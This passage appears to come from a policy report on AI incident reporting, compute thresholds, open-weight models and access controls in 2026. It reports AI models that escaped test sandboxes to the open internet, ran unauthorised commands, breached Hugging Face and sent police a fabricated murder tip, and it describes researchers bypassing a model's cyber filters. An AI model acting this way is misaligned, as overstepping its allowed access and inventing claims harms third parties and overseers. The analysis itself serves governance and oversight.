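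However, the trial was too small to be conclusive, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for newer models. They published the results six months after the last session. If open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, as Mozilla estimates, people could probably download models of similar ability by then. Governments would need to repeat such trials regularly, preferably with the latest models, for the results to guide decisions about access.

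### What a clean record can show

Testers often run a model many times and look for dangerous behaviour. If the model has a probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 trials, that chance is about 5% if *p* is 0.3%. Testers who see no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

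A failure rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million tasks daily. The statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials would therefore take about three million trials without one.

Even those figures are optimistic if the trials are similar, because a thousand versions of the same question may all miss the same weakness. Attackers also search for unusual requests that work, so the failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of how often they will succeed.

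Developers can look for rare failures in records of real use, which are far larger than any test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's search found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during tests. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would almost certainly have included none of the incidents. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

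### What developers must report

Because AI companies hold most of these records, governments have begun to require reports from them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In the European Union, duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

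| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same threshold | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What counts | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also some dangerous deception by a model | Includes injury or death from loss of control or stolen weights | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major infrastructure disruption, or breaches of fundamental rights |
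| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | State government | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under a voluntary code |

Both state laws count a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The European definition is broader, since one death or serious harm to one person's health can be enough.

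Illinois has also passed a law that combines transparency, published safety plans and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports such laws as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. All three states will let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If Congress created such standards, a company could avoid repeating some work.

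California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could still use, but it also prevents people from learning about risks they could protect themselves against. Starting in 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary each year. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators in other states could then see the details without making them public.

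California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of its AI safety law, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Large developers in California must also publish a safety plan and follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this may have broken the law. OpenAI committed $1 billion that month to its programme for protecting essential services, a thousand times the size of a $1 million fine, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

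The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline if it excludes events people could learn from. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law after vetoing a broader bill in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, considers the omission a mistake.

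### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect.

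The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and that it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The warning came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic took 72 of those days to notice what had happened. California's reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, so it would have covered only the last nine days, and Anthropic would have met the deadline. New York's 72-hour limit would probably have required faster notice. But neither state's definition of an incident would have included the tip, because nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived Anthropic to escape its controls. A stricter deadline would therefore have made little difference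 without better monitoring and a wider definition.

Anthropic disclosed the case voluntarily. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around data restrictions. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Without that, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic both to find its models' failures and to judge how serious they are.

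### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a better way to collect warnings before anyone is hurt. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

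The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details and warns the industry. NASA has no power to punish people who report. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this does not apply to crimes or accidents. People have submitted more than two million reports.

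The state AI laws do almost the opposite, requiring companies to report, mostly after serious harm, to a government that can fine them. This duty is useful because a company cannot simply keep quiet about a death. But companies also need a reason to report the smaller failures that often come before one. They could report these confidentially to an independent body that cannot punish them, while still being required to report serious incidents to the government. Without that requirement, a company could use confidentiality to hide its worst failures.

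The AI Incident Database collects many cases that these laws do not cover, but it relies on news reports. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it valuable but note that journalists select which incidents become news. An ordinary AI-written fraud may not attract the attention that an invented murder tip does, especially if the victim is too embarrassed to report it. Some incidents become public only because reporters ask. Bot Mutiny reports that Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had entered three companies' websites during a test until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it.

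A rising number of news reports could mean more incidents or more journalists looking for them. Even an accurate count would not give a failure rate, because the database does not record how often people used the same systems safely. The database is better for discovering kinds of failure that researchers had not considered than for measuring how common those failures are. Aviation's voluntary reports have the same limitation.

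Open-weight models are harder to monitor because a developer who has published one usually cannot see what people do with it. A legal duty on developers to report incidents will therefore produce few reports of misuse. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that covers open models and AI agents. Much of the information would have to come from victims, security firms and the companies whose computers run the models. California allows members of the public to report incidents, but its definition of an incident would exclude most early warnings.

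Narayanan and Kapoor want people to have wide access to AI and governments to have better evidence about how people use it, but open-weight releases take away one of the best sources of that evidence. Governments that permit such releases would have to compensate by collecting more information from places where attacks cause damage, such as hospitals and banks.

### Insiders and outside researchers

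Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported. California's law prohibits large developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and it requires an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late changes to the bill narrowed the protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A contractor or an engineer on another team might discover the same problem, but this law would not protect them. Other state laws protect many workers who report lawbreaking, but they may not cover someone who reports a practice that is dangerous but legal.

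Outside researchers who test AI models' safeguards without permission could lose access or face legal action, because AI companies commonly prohibit attempts to get around those safeguards. Computer security researchers faced a similar risk under American hacking law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, though companies can still sue. Narayanan and Kapoor include legal protections for researchers among their resilience policies. Such protections cost the government little and make it less dependent on companies' accounts of their own products.

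### Whether waiting for evidence favours inaction

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies continue to develop and release models in the meantime, so waiting for more evidence favours opponents of new restrictions, who can always ask for another study. Statistics cannot settle the argument either, because even a million trials without a failure would not prove that a catastrophe is impossible.

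Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that reports may lead to stronger measures, and events in California partly support them. In August 2026, a month after its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

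On 18 November, Newsom proposed giving California the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. His plan would also set minimum safety standards, require outside oversight and limit how far AI systems could improve themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). This detailed proposal came four months after a major incident, which is quick compared with two decades of work on DNA screening. But California's reporting law did not cover the incident. Public disclosure and alarm led to the proposal, so a similar failure that stayed secret might have changed nothing.

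Governments could make this less dependent on publicity by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger which response. For example, a law could restrict access to certain biological abilities if a trial showed that AI had tripled beginners' odds of completing the central laboratory tasks. Developers would know the rule before the results arrived, and officials would find it harder to justify asking for another study. But a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would miss a real tripling about a quarter of the time, so the government would have to pay for larger trials or act on weaker evidence.

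## Why dangerous capabilities become cheaper and spread

A law that restricts a dangerous AI ability has to keep working long after the ability first appears, when many more people can afford it. Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced models can do at a given moment, while a fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner engineer smallpox in a garage.

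Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so few companies can do it and a government can monitor them. But matching a model that was the best two years ago gets cheaper every year. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an even shorter lag, finding that in August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year.

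Most worries about misuse concern a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs a model that is good enough for the job, and the existence of a better one makes little difference to them. Toner compares the falling requirements for building such a model to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Export controls can still limit how many companies build frontier clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they won't stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

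Some people reply that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the best model can protect themselves against attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but it does little for hospitals and others that are slow to install defences.

### The price of an old capability

Suppose a training run costs *C* today, and better methods cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years, the same result costs *C*/*g*ᵗ.

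*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates *g* at about 6. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To measure the effect of extra computation, it compares models within three families of Meta's Llama, because models in the same family share a training recipe. Multiplying the computation by *e* (about 2.72) raised the score by 0.168 on average. Better methods added 0.297 to frontier models' scores each year. To gain that much through computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, which is about 6.

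At that rate, the cost of a $100 million training run falls to about $460,000 ($100 million/6³) after three years. The table also shows the results using the lowest and highest estimates from the three Llama families.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 |
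| 20 times | $5 million | $250,000 | $12,500 |

The uncertainty is even wider than this, from 1 (no decline) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the highest family estimate, which they could not explain. They also had to assume that better methods help equally at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. Someone copying an old capability uses less computation each year, so they may benefit less from new methods than the formula implies.

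The formula also covers only the computation for one successful run. A developer needs data and skilled staff, and has to pay for failed runs. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The two figures cover different periods and the larger one includes much more than training, but the gap suggests that becoming an AI developer costs much more than one run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You says that the big companies use a lot of computation on experiments to find the best training recipes. A follower who already knows the recipe can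 skip many of these experiments.

Cheaper chips, by contrast, lower the cost of training. If a dollar bought a third more computation every year, the estimated training cost after three years would fall from about $460,000 to $195,000. Running the trained model also costs money, and the amount depends on how large the model is and how long it has to work on each task.

### Routes out of the laboratory

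Published methods let a second developer reach a result with less trial and error than the first, and leading companies now guard their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other AI developers.

Suitable chips are already widespread. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it used outside the frontier companies.

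A developer can also train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. This saves some of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was distilled from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the allegation, and Axios gives no proof. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so a developer who can copy from a stronger model might pay less than the formula predicts.

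Open release lets people improve a model as well as use it. In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai's announcement described the new model's hacking abilities as "emergent". Others with the weights and enough computing power can try to improve a model this way, so testing it at release cannot establish how dangerous it will become.

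A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the cost of training and need only the hardware to run them. A criminal can also use a model without having its weights, by paying for an account and hoping that the developer doesn't recognise the misuse. Another developer can use an account to collect the answers it needs for distillation.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* first compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI then had the models attack simulated networks. One was a company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack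 has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have shrunk. AISI's testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

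*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general ability by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

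| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | An index of general ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka | December 2026 | A different index of general ability | About 3 months |

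Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. A model may solve single problems well but fail at a long attack. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in long attacks because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a plan. AISI had also run fewer tests of long attacks and considered them weaker evidence. Epoch AI's later figure therefore doesn't show that the gap in hacking ability grew between July and October.

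Open-weight models are sometimes less far behind in hacking than they are overall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model on hacking. The gap was therefore six months overall and four in hacking, whereas comparing Raschka with Epoch AI would suggest a larger gap in hacking.

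Tests with public questions may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

An estimate can also depend on the day it is made. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed without a better open-weight model. AISI counted from one release date to another, so its figures don't grow as time passes.

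All these measurements record how long open-weight models took to match abilities that they now have. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

### What a compute threshold catches

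California and New York apply their AI safety laws to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Lawmakers chose training computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because they expected the most capable models to need the most computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on that expectation on 4 December 2026, when he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

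Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a discussion on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. But a company with one model above the threshold and several capable ones below it can make the threshold look more reliable than it is, because a rival that trained only models below it might escape the law entirely.

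McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for the failure to cover the Hugging Face breach. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks estimates that the leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

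The lower threshold would cover a given capability for only a limited time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that needs just over 10²⁶ operations today will need fewer than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The government would have to lower the threshold again, and each reduction would cover more developers who pose no particular danger. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. That is less than 0.02% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power, so a secret run would also be harder to find.

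McCandlish wants officials to consider regulating models by what they can do, as well as by the computation used to train them. A capability rule would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. But someone would first have to test each model, including for what it can do after further training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed setting limits on AI development using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not reflect what a model learns from the reinforcement learning that follows.

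### Whether the newest capabilities could stay scarce

Cheap training might not matter much if a dangerous capability stayed expensive to use. The newest models can work on one problem for hours, and each step adds to the cost.

Prices so far are not reassuring. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with China's DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, so a cheaper attempt is not always better value. But on short tasks that DeepSeek's model and Claude Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 per exploit, before users received the update.

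The high cost of running an AI model protects better against mass fraud than against rare, very destructive attacks. A cost of $1,000 per attack would deter a criminal who hoped to steal $200 from one person, but not a gang seeking a ransom from a hospital, and a hostile state might be able to afford even $1 million. Running costs also fall over time as chips improve and developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

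Leading companies could instead stop releasing their best models. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Criminals cannot rent an unreleased model, and rivals cannot distil it. If its developer also keeps the training methods secret, other companies have to discover them independently. This could make the real gap much longer than the published measurements, which mostly compare released models. If an open-weight model overtook Fable 5.2, Raschka's method would show no gap, although Anthropic's November model might still be far ahead.

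In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such restraint no longer served a purpose because freely available models had closed the gap. That was premature, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and AISI still measured a gap of several months. Uren's argument is stronger over a longer period, because withholding a model does not stop several well-funded competitors, some of which publish their weights, from working towards the same ability. The withheld weights can also be stolen.

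Secrecy can also hurt defenders. Toner's adaptation buffer helps them only if they know which abilities are about to spread, and a company that hides a model may deprive them of that warning. The company can avoid this by telling defenders what the model can do or by letting them use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

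## What enforcing limits on access requires

Supporters of nonproliferation worry most about people whom threats do not deter. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to restrain one another because each can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project that looks dangerous. This threat would not deter a terrorist group, which has no data centres to lose. Governments can't count on changing what such a group wants, so they have to limit what it can get. Even hostile governments share an interest in doing this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to have them.

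Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Information security protects model weights and research ideas from thieves and from employees who might leak them. AI security covers the safeguards a company puts around its own model, such as checking who its customers are and refusing dangerous requests. Governments could start with the chips, because few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues also credit export controls with helping to keep nuclear, chemical and biological catastrophes rare. They stress that terrorists could keep using a dangerous published model indefinitely.

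Thompson also argues that a government that holds a model back prevents its unforeseen uses as well as the foreseen ones. Developers do not choose every ability a model acquires and may discover one only after release, and a hospital cannot prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply, quote his description of a view of AI that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against selling dangerous products. Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal in this way.

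The possibility that a model has unforeseen abilities is a good reason for caution, but a government can't use it to decide which models to hold back. Examiners can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of, so a model with an unforeseen ability would pass. That possibility is therefore a better argument for releasing models gradually, with a power to withdraw them, than for licensing them after a single examination. Models can be withdrawn only while the developer controls the weights.

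### Five places to apply a control

Someone who wants a dangerous model can train one, steal one, misuse one that a company rents out, or download one. Controls on access mostly guard separate routes, so an attacker needs only one that is open. Defences against phishing, by contrast, work in sequence, and each stops some of the attackers who got past the last. Suppose that training, theft and rented access are each independently closed to 90% of attackers. Then about 73% of attackers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) find all three routes closed, and the other 27% get a model. If anyone publishes an equally capable model, every attacker can download it.

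| Control point | Who must act | What they check | Common way round | What closing the gap would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers, resellers and export officials | Who buys each chip and where it goes | Front companies and resale | Tracking every chip for its working life |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and inspectors | Who uses large amounts of computing, and for what | Several smaller rentals under different names | Customer records shared between companies and countries |
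| Weights | AI developers | Who can reach or copy the files | Insiders and spies | Vetting staff and isolating computers |
| Hosted access | AI developers and their resellers | Who the user is and what they ask for | Borrowed accounts and disguised requests | Proof of identity, and more refusals of harmless requests |
| Publication | Developers and download sites | What the model can do before its weights go online | Publishing from another country | Agreement among all countries with capable developers |

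Hendrycks and colleagues want chip sellers to apply for a licence that names the recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit the buyer to check whether the chips were still there. The chips could also report their location by timing signals to and from known landmarks. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within roughly 100 km of the landmark. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer. The smuggler's best option would be to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer for it, so the chip also needs protection against tampering.

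A chip could also be made to stop working unless it regularly renewed its authorisation, much as an owner can disable a stolen phone. Hendrycks and colleagues think manufacturers could add such features to existing chips through a software update. They expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it. An update won't help with chips whose owners refuse to install it.

The nonproliferation case for concentrating on chips rests on a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation holds across models of different sizes, but the computation needed for a particular ability falls every year. As it falls, untracked chips matter more. A register that tracked 99.9% of the computing power in Epoch AI's worldwide estimate would still miss the equivalent of 20,000 H100 chips. In 100 days, a group that gathered them all could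 complete about seven simultaneous training runs of 10²⁵ operations each.

Satellites can help find large undeclared data centres, but an inspector cannot tell from an image of a building whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the operator was following the rules, so that no human inspector would see trade secrets. They call this idea speculative. Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector.

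Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately aim for less than complete security for model weights. They want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who believe that everyone should have the technology, but they think keeping out the most capable foreign intelligence services is implausible. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Dismissing them would send talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some risk that China will steal a model because they fear the publication of weights more, and they expect China to have its own reasons for keeping dangerous weights from terrorists.

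### Chips that went missing

Nvidia designs most of the chips that the leading AI companies use. In the first week of December 2026, committees in both houses of Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Huang said he had not known about the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he told Bloomberg earlier in the year.

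The investigation is at an early stage. The House Intelligence Committee has a briefing planned for the following week, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Senators have begun discussing subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

It is unwise to rely on the seller to track where chips go. A chipmaker can count the chips it ships, but that doesn't establish where they are a year later, and the company has little financial reason to look for evidence that would lose it a customer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gave the example of a buyer in Singapore who obtains chips under a valid licence and sends them on to China. The paper proposed more inspectors, cameras that reveal tampering, and supervised disposal of chips that owners declare obsolete. These measures would need money and the consent of the countries where the chips are.

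### Eighteen days in June

Governments can cut off hosted access much faster. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the filters. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

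According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to block all foreign nationals from using both models. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, though the company could apply for licences to make exceptions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans and organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems.

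The bypass was probably not dangerous enough to justify this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model the company tested could produce the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no specific account of the danger that outsiders could weigh against it.

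The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends private letters telling chip exporters they need a licence to deal with particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national had no precedent.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers the department cited for its order. One allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians. The department had previously advised companies that using software on someone else's server was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would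 let the department regulate such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The same day, after a request from the administration, OpenAI said it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the withdrawal followed security commitments by Anthropic, which promised government testers earlier access to some new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than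 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

One letter closed a suspected gap within hours and led to better testing. This supports the case for nonproliferation, since no government could have done that with an open-weight model. But the letter required a check that Anthropic could not perform. To comply without shutting out Americans, the company would have had to collect proof of nationality from an enormous number of people, and a foreign attacker could still have borrowed an American's account. Nationality is also poor evidence of intent, and the order barred Canadian hospitals from using Fable 5 while leaving American criminals free to use it.

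Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four questions:

- How far does the bypass take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

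By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first question. If the government had adopted such a scale before June, both sides would have known what score justified a shutdown. The companies drafting the scale have products at stake, so the government would need its own testers to do the scoring.

### Who approves a release

The federal government still reviews new models without a law written for that purpose. An executive order on 2 June created a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. By December, Hashim and colleagues considered the administration's approach close to requiring developers to get approval before release. A White House body called the SI Force has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

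During the June dispute, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the law set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Three bills in Congress would create such a process. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
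|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
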